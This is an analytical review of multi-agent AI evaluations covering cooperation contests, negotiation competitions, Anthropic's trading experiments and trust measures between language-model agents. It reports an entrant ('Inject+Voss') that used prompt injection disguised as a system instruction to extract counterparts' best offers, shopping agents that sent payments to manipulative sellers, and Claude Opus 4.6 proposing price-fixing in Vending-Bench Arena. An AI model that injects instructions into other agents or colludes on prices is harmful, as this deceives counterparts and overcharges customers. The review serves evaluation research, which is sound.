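Most entries did no better than the baseline, and only five were significantly better. The average score was 0.426 on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in a scenario. Agents averaged nearly 90% of the maximum in one scenario and more than half in several others, but did relatively poorly in most. A low score doesn't necessarily mean an agent played poorly, because a stubborn partner may make the theoretical maximum unattainable.

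The organisers labelled each scenario with the skills it required before the contest began. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was also the main skill that separated the best entries from the baseline. But with eight labels and only 14 held-out scenarios, it is hard to tell which skill caused the difficulty.

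Smith and colleagues name further limits. Several participants reported much higher scores in development than in the evaluation, so they may have fitted their agents too closely to the public scenarios. The model sometimes produced irrelevant output, which can be mistaken for a failure to cooperate. The scenarios are all text and cover only some of the situations in which agents might cooperate.

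The contest's most important limitation for readers today is that it used only Gemma 2, a small model from 2024. It seems no one has published a repeat with 2026 models. The rankings show which harnesses got the most out of Gemma 2, but a stronger model might need less help with persuasion or make some of those harnesses unnecessary.

### One model or several

Running every agent in a simulated society on the same model makes it easier to compare harnesses, but it can hide what happens when different models interact. In the donation game, agents in a group that always gives earn 60 points each, and agents in a group that never gives earn nothing, so testing one model at a time would put the givers well ahead. But if one agent that never gives joins three that always give, it earns 90 points and they earn 30 each.

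Shared resources can be even more sensitive to a single member. In one of Melting Pot's orchards, a patch of apples stops regrowing once someone picks the last apple. Suppose seven out of eight models show restraint and one does not. If each model were tested only with copies of itself, seven of the eight groups would preserve their apples, but a group with one agent from each model would lose them. Another orchard has rooms that a single player can defend, which reduces this risk. Similarly, a model's success rate in GovSim's shared fishery may not hold when it fishes alongside other models.

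Cat & Dog and similar games allow a more direct comparison, because Hayler and colleagues also paired different programs written by the same model:

| Game | One program in both roles | Two programs from one model | Programs from different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Ten-round signalling game | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Tiny Hanabi, modified | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
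| Narrow tunnel | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |

In the ten-round game, mixing models lowered scores by about 50 points, on top of the loss from using separate programs. The other differences between the last two columns are small or uncertain, partly because the middle column is based on only three pairings per model. In the narrow tunnel, where two agents have to take turns passing, programs from different models did slightly better.

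The averages also combine very different results for different models. Gemini 3 Pro's programs always used the same convention in Cat & Dog, so they earned the full 10 points with each other and −1.63 with other models' programs. Claude Opus 4.5's programs earned −7.50 with each other. Different models can also share a convention. In the modified Tiny Hanabi game, nearly all the programs matched A to 1 and C to 2, and earned more than the 8 points available from playing safe.

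Other-Play is a training method that discourages agents from relying on arbitrary conventions. Researchers usually test such methods by pairing agents from separate training runs of the same code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) found that, for Other-Play, this was a reasonable substitute for pairing agents from independently varied implementations. Gemini's results suggest that evaluators of language models can't assume the same and should include partners from other developers.

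### Whose payoff should count

In a mixed-motive test, the evaluator has to decide whether to reward an agent for its own earnings or for the group's. In the donation game with unconditional givers, an agent that never gives earns 90 points instead of 60 but lowers the group's total from 240 to 180. With partners that retaliate, an agent that gives scores higher on both measures.

Across Melting Pot's scenarios, prosocial agents earned less reward on average than their selfish counterparts, but the unfamiliar background agents usually earned more when they played with prosocial ones. A developer who chose agents by their own reward would therefore prefer the selfish ones, even though these usually left their partners worse off.

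Smith and colleagues try to avoid the choice by designing situations in which agents do well only by finding gains for everyone, so that individual earnings can be used to measure cooperation. This works only as far as the design succeeds, but they say the contest's test scenarios contained multiple opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour.

Adding up the group's points assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone, which is hard to justify when one player's points come from visiting a favourite pub and another's from being with friends. A total also doesn't show how the points are shared, so Leibo and colleagues also measure equality among the background agents. But equality alone can miss serious harm. In the donation game, all three partners earn half as much when the visitor never gives, yet their earnings remain equal.

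Someone buying an agent to bargain for them can reasonably use the agent's own payoff as the main score, provided the test includes partners that can retaliate. An organisation that runs a shared marketplace has more reason to look at total earnings and at what the worst-off participants earn. Both can use the same test if the published results list the agent's earnings and its partners' earnings separately.

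## Negotiation and market experiments

Either side in a negotiation can usually walk away, so an agent's earnings depend on how often its counterparts accept a deal and on the terms it gets.

### Measuring a negotiation

Suppose a seller can get €100 for a used bicycle from a dealer, and a buyer can get an equally good one elsewhere for €200. Negotiators call these fallback options BATNAs, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Any price between €100 and €200 leaves both sides better off, and the €100 gap is the surplus they can divide. Evaluators use five main measures:

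- deal rate: the share of negotiations that end in an agreement
- price: what the buyer pays
- share of the surplus: how much of the €100 each side gets, so that €180 gives the seller 80%
- joint value: what both sides gain together
- promises kept: the share of its commitments that an agent later honours

When price is the only issue, every deal on the bicycle creates the same joint value, €100. With several issues, some deals are better for both sides than others. For example, a landlord who cares most about a long lease and a tenant who cares most about the rent can both gain by agreeing to a long lease at a lower rent.

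Now compare two sellers who each negotiate with many such buyers. One bargains hard and the other is easygoing:

| | Hard bargainer | Easygoing seller |
|---|---|---|
| Deal rate | 40% | 90% |
| Average price when there is a deal | €180 | €145 |
| Seller's gain per deal | €80 | €45 |
| Seller's gain per negotiation | €32 | €40.50 |
| Buyer's gain per negotiation | €8 | €49.50 |

The hard bargainer gains far more on the deals it closes but less overall, because most of its buyers leave. If *d* is the deal rate, *g* the average gain per deal and *b* the payoff when talks fail, the average gain per negotiation is

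$$V = d\,g + (1 - d)\,b.$$

Here *b* is zero, so the hard bargainer would need to close about 51% of its negotiations to catch up.

A high deal rate isn't always good. If a dealer would pay the seller €200 and the buyer could get the same item elsewhere for €150, any deal between the two leaves at least one of them worse off. *TERMS Bench*, which runs 13 language models through the same 1,800 negotiations against a fixed simulator, therefore calculates a model's share of the surplus only where a deal could benefit both sides. It also runs three simple programs that concede at a fixed rate, to show how much of a model's score requires skill.

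### The MIT negotiation competition

In February 2025, researchers at MIT held a round robin modelled on Axelrod's tournaments. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that PNAS published in 2026, describes the competition. Participants wrote prompts telling a language model how to negotiate. They didn't know the exact scenarios of the final, so the prompts had to work in any role.

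The final had three scenarios. In one, a buyer and a seller bargained over the price of a chair. In the other two, a landlord negotiated with a tenant and a recruiter with a job candidate, both over several issues.

The organisers collected 180,098 transcripts, which is consistent with a complete round robin in which every agent met every other once in each role. The preliminary practice round had 254 entrants and one scenario, giving 254 × 253 = 64,262 negotiations. The final had 197 entrants and three scenarios, giving 3 × 197 × 196 = 115,836. So about a third of the transcripts come from the practice round. In the final, each pair met only twice per scenario, but each agent's average is taken over 392 negotiations per scenario.

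The organisers scored four things:

- value claimed: the gain over the agent's BATNA in the chair negotiation, and points in the other two
- value created: both sides' points added together, in the two scenarios with several issues
- subjective value: how the counterpart rated the outcome, the process, the fairness and the relationship
- efficiency: how few messages the agents needed to reach a deal

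A failed chair negotiation earned zero. In the other two scenarios, an agent without a deal received 500 points, out of a possible 3,500. In those scenarios, an agent that averaged 2,500 points per deal but closed only half its negotiations would average 1,500 points overall, less than the 1,715 for an agent that averaged 2,000 per deal and closed 81%.

### What warmth did

GPT-4.5 rated every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and self-interest. A researcher rated a subset to check the model's ratings. The team then looked at how warmth and dominance related to the results.

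Warm agents closed more deals in all types of negotiation. In scenarios with several issues, they also earned more points and created more joint value. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and their advantage in joint value was no longer significant. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that warmth helps mainly by avoiding breakdowns rather than by getting better terms.

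The second comparison can mislead because the two agents may close deals with different counterparts. Suppose half of all counterparts are flexible and half are stubborn. A cold agent gains 60 from each flexible counterpart and gets no deal with the stubborn ones. A warm agent also gains 60 from each flexible counterpart, and it gains 20 from each stubborn one. On closed deals, the cold agent averages 60 and the warm agent 40, although the warm agent never got worse terms from the same counterpart. Over all negotiations, the warm agent averages 40 and the cold agent 30. Comparing the agents only on counterparts with which both closed a deal would show whether warmth leads to worse terms.

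The effect of warmth is also uncertain because the researchers did not assign it at random. Friendly prompts may also have been clearer or more careful, and the main analysis accounts for only warmth and dominance. Adding friendly sentences to half of the prompts and leaving the rest unchanged would have been a more direct test.

The overall ranking also favors warm agents because it includes the impression an agent makes on its counterparts. The results for deals and points don't have this bias.

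### The ruthless agent and the therapist

One entrant named its agent "The Art of the Deal" and told it to use ruthless tactics because only winning mattered. According to the press release on GlobeNewswire (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, and it claimed little value. Like the hard bargainer in the bicycle example, it lost deals, but it may not have got the good terms that bargainer did.

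In the preprint, dominant agents earned more points on the deals they closed, and dominance had no significant effect on how often they closed one. Talks failed more often when agents lacked warmth. An agent can be both warm and dominant. "Therapist 2.0", for example, had instructions to build rapport above everything else, and then to use what it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It did well at closing deals, claiming value, creating value and leaving a good impression.

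This agent also shows why the researchers' own comparison with Axelrod is limited. A "nice" program in Axelrod's tournaments was one that never defected first, whereas warmth in this competition describes how an agent talks, and Therapist 2.0 was warm in order to take more. The competition provides good evidence that friendly language can help an agent get deals, but little evidence about whether generous behaviour does.

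Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating anyway.

### How the winner prepared

The overall winner, NegoMate, used chain-of-thought reasoning, which means that the model wrote out intermediate steps before replying. Its prompt made it prepare in a fixed order:

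1. Work out its role and rank its goals.
2. Put a value on each item or issue.
3. Set an acceptable price range and a point at which to walk away.
4. Consider what the counterpart wants and what it might know.
5. Compare several strategies and pick one.

The prompt also included safeguards to keep this preparation hidden from the counterpart. Most of the preparation is standard advice from negotiation textbooks, but people seldom have time to follow all of it before every conversation. The agent closed 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, the 97th for the impression it made and the 93rd for value claimed.

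The agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, a message that tricks a model into treating an opponent's text as an instruction. It sent its counterparts what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one, and assured them that it would not see the answer. It then pressed for the best offer its counterpart had revealed.

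The agent that cheated would have placed first on earnings alone, but it didn't win overall because its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 4% for subjective value.

### Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini

All entrants used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The organisers chose it because it was fast and cheap and followed the participants' instructions more faithfully than the other OpenAI models they tried. They also reduced the randomness in its replies. As in the Concordia Contest, using one model for all entrants makes it much easier to compare the prompts themselves.

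But the counterparts were all GPT-4o-mini as well, so the competition measured how that model reacts to warmth, threats and trickery. The ruthless agent did badly because its counterparts walked away, which the organisers had told them they could do. If the buyers in the bicycle example always stayed and accepted €180, the hard bargainer would earn €80 per negotiation, far more than the easygoing seller.

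Older results suggest that reactions do vary. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Claude 2, and found that a model could substantially raise its win rate by acting aggressively or pretending to be desperate. Its models, scenarios and measure differed from those in the MIT study, so it doesn't contradict the MIT result, but it is a reason not to assume that warmth works best against every model.

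The advantage of chain-of-thought prompting may depend even more on the model. GPT-4o-mini doesn't reason at length unless prompted to, whereas many current models do so by default, so an instruction to prepare carefully would probably help them less. Newer models are also far better negotiators to begin with. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5 matched or outperformed business-school students who had taken a semester of negotiation training.

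There is some evidence that the reactions aren't specific to one model. When people negotiated with the agents, their ratings of the experience correlated with other agents' ratings (*r* = 0.54). The correlation supports using GPT-4o-mini to judge the impression an agent makes, but not to predict when a person or another model would walk away.

Rerunning the final with other models would be the obvious next step, and the researchers suggest using the prompts for this. Cost isn't a great obstacle. The final would cost roughly $150 with GPT-4o-mini and $2,000 with the larger GPT-4o, at the prices and message lengths in the preprint and assuming the recruitment talks were as long as the rental ones. A reasoning model would cost more, but evaluators could run it on a sample of the pairings.

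### Project Deal: the same market four times

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) varied the model, whereas the MIT competition used one model and varied the prompts. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them, each with a budget of $100. Claude first interviewed each employee briefly about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how the agent should behave. The agents then posted offers and haggled in a Slack channel without human involvement.

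The company ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and the same goods. In two copies, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know that the models differed, or which copy was the real one, until they had completed a survey.

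In the real market, which used only Opus, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The mixed markets show what the stronger model was worth:

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
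| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

The median price was $12, so a couple of dollars is a noticeable difference. A broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. That gap was unusually large. The average difference for items that both models sold was $3.64.

The price estimates compare the same item across markets, but only where agents agreed on a sale. Anthropic acknowledges that if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities, part of its price advantage may come from that and not from haggling.

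The company also reports that Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers but $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 difference is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model on the price of the same item, so the two groups of buyers probably bought different goods.

The two price effects almost cancel when both sides use the same model. If a Haiku seller and a Haiku buyer both switch to Opus, the estimated price change is $2.68 − $2.45, or about 23 cents. A better agent makes its owner money mostly at the counterpart's expense, so the advantage disappears once everybody has one. The two extra deals per person are harder to interpret, because Opus may have found trades that Haiku would have missed, or it may have reached them before another person's agent did.

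### Did the losers notice?

The people represented by Haiku didn't seem to notice that they had done worse. In the survey, people rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 ranked their results with Opus higher and 11 ranked their results with Haiku higher.

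This is weaker evidence than it looks. If the two ends of the fairness scale stand for the buyer and the seller, deals unfair to Haiku sellers and deals unfair to Haiku buyers pull the average in opposite directions. The average could then be close to 4 even if Haiku got unfair deals in both roles. Splitting the ratings by Haiku's role would show whether this happened.

The ranking question avoids that problem but had only 28 respondents. At least 20 of them would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so a moderate preference could easily go undetected. Owners of a Haiku agent may not have noticed, or some may have noticed a little.

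Participants would have even less information in ordinary life. The survey showed them their results from all four markets, whereas a customer sees one price and never learns what another agent would have got.

### Instructions mattered less, perhaps

Some participants had asked their agents to be friendly, and others wanted them to bargain hard. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking prices, the company found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on what sellers got. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less either. The company concluded that model quality mattered much more than instructions.

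But the experiment measured the effect of the model more precisely than the effect of aggressive instructions. The same people had Opus in some markets and Haiku in others, which allowed comparisons within each person, but nobody switched between an aggressive agent and a friendly one. The estimated effect of aggressive instructions on the chance of a sale was 5.2 percentage points, nearly as large as the 6.6 for Opus, but its *p*-value of 0.43 implies a 95% interval from roughly −8 to +18 points. Project Deal therefore does not establish whether aggressive instructions help, hurt or do nothing.

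This is consistent with the MIT competition, where prompts separated the top entrants from the bottom ones, because a complete method for preparing and bargaining is a much bigger change to a prompt than a sentence about tone. The MIT entrants spent days refining detailed strategies, and one wrote an attack, while the employees answered a few questions in an interview that lasted less than ten minutes.

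### Project Swap: rerunning a market dozens of times

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) is a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they like to read. Their agents then pitched books to each other and traded them. Afterwards, Anthropic reran every market dozens of times with other models and instructions.

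The model again affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. The evidence is better than in Project Deal because the company set the instructions itself and could change them while the people and the books stayed the same.

A single market run can't separate an agent's skill from the appeal of the goods it happens to have. Rerunning the market with the same goods but a different model cancels out that appeal, just as replaying poker hands with the seats swapped cancels out the cards. Averaging over more runs reduces the luck that remains. With 36 runs for each model, the typical error from luck is a sixth of what it would be with one.

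Reruns also increase the number of independent observations. The 186 deals in Project Deal's real market are not independent, because once one agent has bought the snowboard, every other agent faces a different market. For questions about the market as a whole, such as how many people end up with something they like, that market provides only one observation, while dozens of reruns provide dozens.

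An evaluator can also use these experiments to separate private from shared gains by upgrading one person's agent first and then everyone's. If upgrading one agent helps its owner but upgrading all of them helps nobody, the better model only moves value from one person to another.

Project Swap also measured the agents in a way that didn't depend on the trades. Participants ranked ten books themselves, and Anthropic compared each person's ranking with the one their agent had made for them. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, where random guessing would get half right. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent had about 27 in the right order and 18 in the wrong one. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which is fair, but an agent with that many errors could still easily swap a book its owner would have liked for one they wouldn't.

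The company concludes that the markets fell short mainly because agents had too little information about their owners, not because they traded badly. Evaluating only the negotiations would not have revealed this, since an agent can negotiate a good price for a book its owner doesn't want.

Both experiments used only Claude models, and all the participants were Anthropic employees, so rerunning the experiments with the same group can't show how other people or agents would behave. The participants were trading with colleagues for small stakes, and one Project Deal participant asked for a gentle agent because he didn't want his coworkers to see him as a haggler. Strangers with more money at risk might instruct their agents differently, and agents from other developers might exploit Claude or be exploited by it. Anthropic also charges more for its stronger models, so an independent replication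 of its finding that stronger models get better deals would be valuable.

### Choosing among sellers, and agreeing on prices

Tests of one-to-one bargaining also leave out how agents choose between competing offers. Microsoft researchers studied this in Magentic Marketplace (2025), a simulated market where some agents shop on behalf of customers and others represent businesses. All the models they tested strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer.

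A seller could exploit this bias by answering at once with a mediocre offer, and its high sales would look like negotiating skill. Evaluators can check for it by sending the same offers in a different order and seeing whether the choice changes. Project Deal limited the problem by letting agents act in random order, so no agent was consistently first.

The Microsoft researchers also let sellers try to manipulate the shopping agents, for example with false credentials or prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all these attempts, but under prompt injection GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the manipulative sellers. The success of Inject+Voss against GPT-4o-mini may therefore be due as much to that model as to the tactic.

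In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, each agent runs a competing vending machine and can email the others. In a run from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its competitors, who agreed and raised theirs. The final score is the money each agent makes, so the price-fixing counted in Claude's favour.

Counting kept promises can mislead in market experiments, because an agreement between sellers may harm their customers. If two agents agree to charge $2.50 for a drink and one then charges $2.30, that agent has broken its promise, but its customers pay less. If both keep the agreement, they score perfectly on reliability while customers pay the higher price. Evaluators should therefore record what each agreement was about and who gained from it, as well as how many agreements the agents made and broke.

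## Measuring trust between agents

A market log can show that an agent broke an agreement, but not whether its counterparts had relied on it. To find out how much one agent trusts another, evaluators have to ask it or infer the answer from what it does. They have six main instruments, and each can give a high reading for reasons other than trust:

| Instrument | What the evaluator observes | What else could explain a high reading |
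|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How the agent rates a counterpart | Politeness, or a habit of agreeing |
| Investment game | How much it hands over in the hope of a return | Generosity, or a taste for risk |
| Reliance on a peer's answer | Whether it adopts the answer | The answer looks right anyway |
| Openness to persuasion | Whether it changes its mind after a peer argues | A good argument, or a weakly held view |
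| Checking | How seldom it pays to check a peer's work | Thrift, or carelessness |
| Internal representations | Patterns in the numbers a model computes as it reads | The pattern tracks something else, such as friendliness |

High trust on one measure and low trust on another can be consistent. For example, a person might like a colleague and lend them money but still check their calculations.

### The investment game

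Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the best-known behavioural measure of trust in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History* (1995). A sender has 10 units and chooses how many to send to a partner. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return.

Suppose the sender sends 8 and keeps 2. The 8 becomes 24, the partner returns 20% of it, or 4.8, and the sender ends with 6.8. It would have had 10 if it had sent nothing. If the sender sends *s* and the partner returns a share *r*, the sender ends with

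$$10 - s + 3rs = 10 + (3r - 1)\,s.$$

Sending therefore pays only if more than a third comes back. If the partner returns half, a sender who sends everything ends with 15.

The amount sent measures trust, and the share returned measures trustworthiness. But the formula also shows that a sender who cares only about its own average earnings should send everything if it expects more than a third back, and nothing if it expects less. A sender who sends 4 must be considering something else, such as caution or fairness.

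Generosity is the most obvious one. In *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (2004), James Cox controls for it by adding a second game in which the partner receives the tripled money but can't return any. Whatever people send in that game is a gift. If senders give 8 on average in the investment game and 5 in the gift version, only the remaining 3 is evidence of trust. (A third game does the same for the partner, to separate repaying a favour from ordinary generosity.)

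This control is easy to run on a language model, because the evaluator can give the same model both versions in separate conversations. Cox's control doesn't account for the model's willingness to take risks. To test for that, an evaluator could replace the partner with a lottery that has the same odds and see whether the model sends as much.

### What survey answers predict in people

Surveys have long asked people whether most others can be trusted, which takes much less effort than running games. In *Measuring Trust* (2000), Edward Glaeser and colleagues compared Harvard undergraduates' answers to such questions with their behaviour. The answers predicted how trustworthy the students were much better than how much they trusted others. Past trusting behaviour, such as lending things to friends, did predict how much they trusted others.

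A survey that appears to measure trust may measure trustworthiness, perhaps because people judge others by themselves. Social scientists still disagree about how closely the different measures match. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, then make a similar comparison for models.

### Three ways to build trust

Buyl and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025. In each test, one copy of a model was the trustee, which tried to win trust, and another copy of the same model was the trustor, whose trust the researchers measured. They built trust in three ways:

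- Generated rapport: the two copies made small talk for three turns each. Different versions told the trustee to use humour, compliments, empathy and so on.
- A prewritten conversation: the trustor received one of six scripts as if it had taken part, for example as a gaming partner or a therapy client.
- A system prompt: standing instructions described the trustee to the trustor as, say, a trusted confidant or a long-time collaborator. The researchers ran these with and without small talk.

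That makes 24 variants. After each one, the researchers applied three measures and compared the results with the model's answers in a fresh conversation.

The first measure was an 18-item version of Rempel's trust scale, a questionnaire about partners in close relationships. It covers dependability, faith and predictability. GPT-4o gave much higher faith scores after rapport, and Gemini gave higher scores for both faith and predictability. DeepSeek's answers barely changed. No model gave significantly higher scores for dependability.

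The second measure was a set of 12 money games, each played with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. Building trust mostly worked for Gemini and did little for GPT-4o. When the stakes were high, DeepSeek invested significantly less after some of the treatments.

The third was openness to persuasion. The trustee argued against the trustor's usual answer to 434 contentious yes-or-no questions and 1,225 questions about which of two politicians had done more good. The arguments were identical in every variant, yet all three ways of building trust significantly raised the share of answers that the trustor changed. This is probably the study's most worrying result, because a few turns of small talk made the models easier to persuade. Telling the trustor that it was talking to another language model had much less effect.

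### How far the measures agree

Buyl and colleagues ranked the 24 variants by how much each raised each score. The rankings were similar across the three parts of the questionnaire, across the three budgets, and across the two persuasion tasks. But the correlations between rankings from different kinds of measure ranged from low to strongly negative. For example, small talk combined with a trusting system prompt worked best for persuasion and worst for the money games.

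The paper concludes that asking models about their trust can mislead, which seems right. But these correlations compare ways of building trust, averaged over three models. They don't show that a model that reports high trust will be hard to persuade or will keep its money. Testing either claim would require many models, or many counterparts for each model.

Each measure also has flaws that could lower the agreement. Some questionnaire items combine two parts that call for opposite answers. One item covers both whether the partner is unpredictable and whether others can always tell what it will do next. A model that finds its partner predictable should disagree with the first part and agree with the second, but it can give only one number.

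The money games measure other things besides trust. Two of the 12 are simply requests for a gift, and Cox's control subtracts that kind of giving from the result. Two others describe a joint project that pays out two or five times the total investment, split equally. Each dollar a player invests returns $1 or $2.50 to that player whatever the partner does, so neither game requires trust. The researchers average all 12 games into one score. Nobody plays the partner, so no model learns whether its trust was justified.

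The persuasion score counts any change of answer, whether or not the new answer is better. Even without trust-building, the three models changed between 36% and 78% of their answers to the contentious questions. Some system prompts also come close to instructing the trustor to change its answer. One includes a statement that the trustor is open to persuasion, and another that it wants to learn from a more experienced model. The rapport and the prewritten scripts contain no such instruction, so their effect on persuasion is better evidence.

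### Picking out the reliable peer

None of these measures tests whether the trust is deserved, because the trustee never does anything to earn it. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the tested model some evidence. The model sees how four peers answered five earlier questions and has to name the most trustworthy peer. It then sees the peers' answers to a new question before giving its own.

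In the harder version of the test, one language model writes all four peers' answers. One peer is always right, and the other three give plausible answers that contain small errors. Guessing would find the reliable peer 25% of the time. The table shows how often each model found it on two sets of exam questions, MMLU-Pro and the more difficult GPQA, when peers gave answers without reasons:

| Model | Finds reliable peer, MMLU-Pro | Finds reliable peer, GPQA | Own accuracy, MMLU-Pro | Own accuracy when peers swap |
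|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8% | 92.5% | 97.8% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.9% | 90.0% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.3% | 85.0% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.7% | 52.5% | 82.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.7% | 40.0% | 83.3% | 62.2% |

Only the two small Qwen models had been trained on this task. Qwen3-8B found the reliable peer on 16 of the 40 GPQA questions (40%), where guessing would average 10. With so few questions, the 95% interval runs from about 25% to 55%, so the model may be doing little better than chance.

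The history lists each peer's answers but not which ones were correct. A model has to solve the old questions itself to work out which peers were right. This probably explains why the small models do so much worse on GPQA. The test therefore measures knowledge as well as judgement of others. Marking the correct answers in the history would separate the two.

### Whether agents act on what they recognise

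The last column of the table comes from a test in which the peer with the perfect record answers the new question incorrectly and one with a bad record answers it correctly. A model that ignores the peers' history should do about as well as before, while one that relies on it should do worse.

All five models did worse when their peers became unreliable, so they were using what they had learned about them. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, dropped from 97.8% to 66.7%. It makes sense to trust a peer with a perfect record, so this reliance isn't a flaw in itself. Gemini scored 85.6% alone, so trusting the peer raised its score by about 12 points when the peer stayed reliable and lowered it by about 19 when the peer became unreliable. On these figures, relying on the peer raises Gemini's average score unless the peer is unreliable on more than about 39% of questions.

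The models may have used the history only because Zhou and colleagues made them. In their method, the model sees only the history at first and writes down whom it trusts before it sees the new question. In an earlier experiment, two models with 3 billion parameters saw everything at once. When peers explained their answers, the swap lowered these models' accuracy by at most about 5 points, and accuracy rose slightly on programming questions. The models were judging the answers in front of them and mostly ignoring the history.

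The same models also relied too much on their peers. When Qwen2.5-3B saw only its peers' answers, it got 73% of maths questions right if one of the two peers was correct, but 5.4% if both were wrong. A version that trained and worked alone got 65%. Training had encouraged this reliance, because one of the two peers had always been right.

Recognising an unreliable counterpart may help even less in a negotiation. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury et al., 2026), five agents negotiated over 20 different projects in a row. One agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. A deal needed four of the five votes, so the saboteur couldn't block it alone, and every negotiation had at least one deal acceptable to all four honest agents.

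After each game, the agents gave each other trust scores from 0 to 1, which they carried into the next game. By the fifth game, honest agents in the main setting gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments. But agents that had scores and no instructions on how to use them did not reach significantly more deals than agents without scores.

The written reasoning suggests one cause. Some honest agents rightly distrusted the saboteur and predicted that it would vote no, but they wrongly concluded that the deal was lost, so they voted no as well.

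The researchers then gave Grok 4.1 Fast the same scores with instructions for using them. In one of the two settings, this raised the share of games that ended in a deal from 35.5–45% to 61.5–66%, depending on how the agents had worked out the scores. Sarker and colleagues define the *trust–agreement gap* as the difference between the best agreement rate a model could reach with its existing trust and the rate it reaches. No experiment can cover every possible instruction, so the measured gap is only a lower bound.

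Two controls tested whether the instructions alone would have been enough to produce the gain. Grok reached a deal in 49% of games in this setting when every trust score was fixed at 0.5, and in 55.5% when the scores were random. Accurate scores therefore helped, but they probably account for only part of the gain, because random scores came close to the same result. In the other setting the gains were small and could be due to chance, and the instructions made no significant difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it was generally good at spotting the saboteur.

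### Paying to check

An agent that trusts a teammate can save itself the trouble of checking their work. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, uses this as a measure. Four agents try to escape from a room by assembling a four-part password, and each knows the answer to one part. The game works as follows:

1. Each agent starts with four coins. In each round it can pass, pay a coin to check one part for itself, or volunteer a password.
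2. A correct password frees everyone still alive. A wrong one kills the volunteer.
3. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random.
4. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins, and dead agents score zero.

Three of the agents are copies of the tested model, and the fourth is a script whose reliability Chen controls. Because some models check a lot by default, Chen compares each model with a version of itself that has no memory of earlier games. If the version with memory checks less, Chen counts the difference as trust.

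| Model | Checks per game, no memory | With a reliable teammate | After one failure in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

The four larger models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85% when the scripted teammate was always right. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed how much it checked. The paper contradicts itself on whether the drop for GPT-5.4-mini is statistically significant.

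This measure has an advantage over a questionnaire, because saying "I trust you" carries no risk, while leaving an answer unchecked can be fatal. It also controls for agents skipping checks to save resources, since checking uses the same resources with and without memory.

But the table counts checks on the whole team, not just on the scripted teammate. Without memory, only about 7% of GPT-5.1's checks went to that teammate, or roughly 0.2 per game. Its total fell by 2.4 per game, so most of the drop must come from copies of GPT-5.1 checking each other less. The drop is therefore better evidence of growing trust in a team that works well than of trust in one proven partner. A cleaner test would be to script two teammates, one reliable and one not, and compare the checks on each.

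Which teammate a model checks after a failure is more informative. When the scripted teammate failed in the first game and was right from then on, GPT-5.1 raised the share of its checks directed at that teammate from 7% to 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 3% to 28%. The two Claude models kept spreading their checks across the team.

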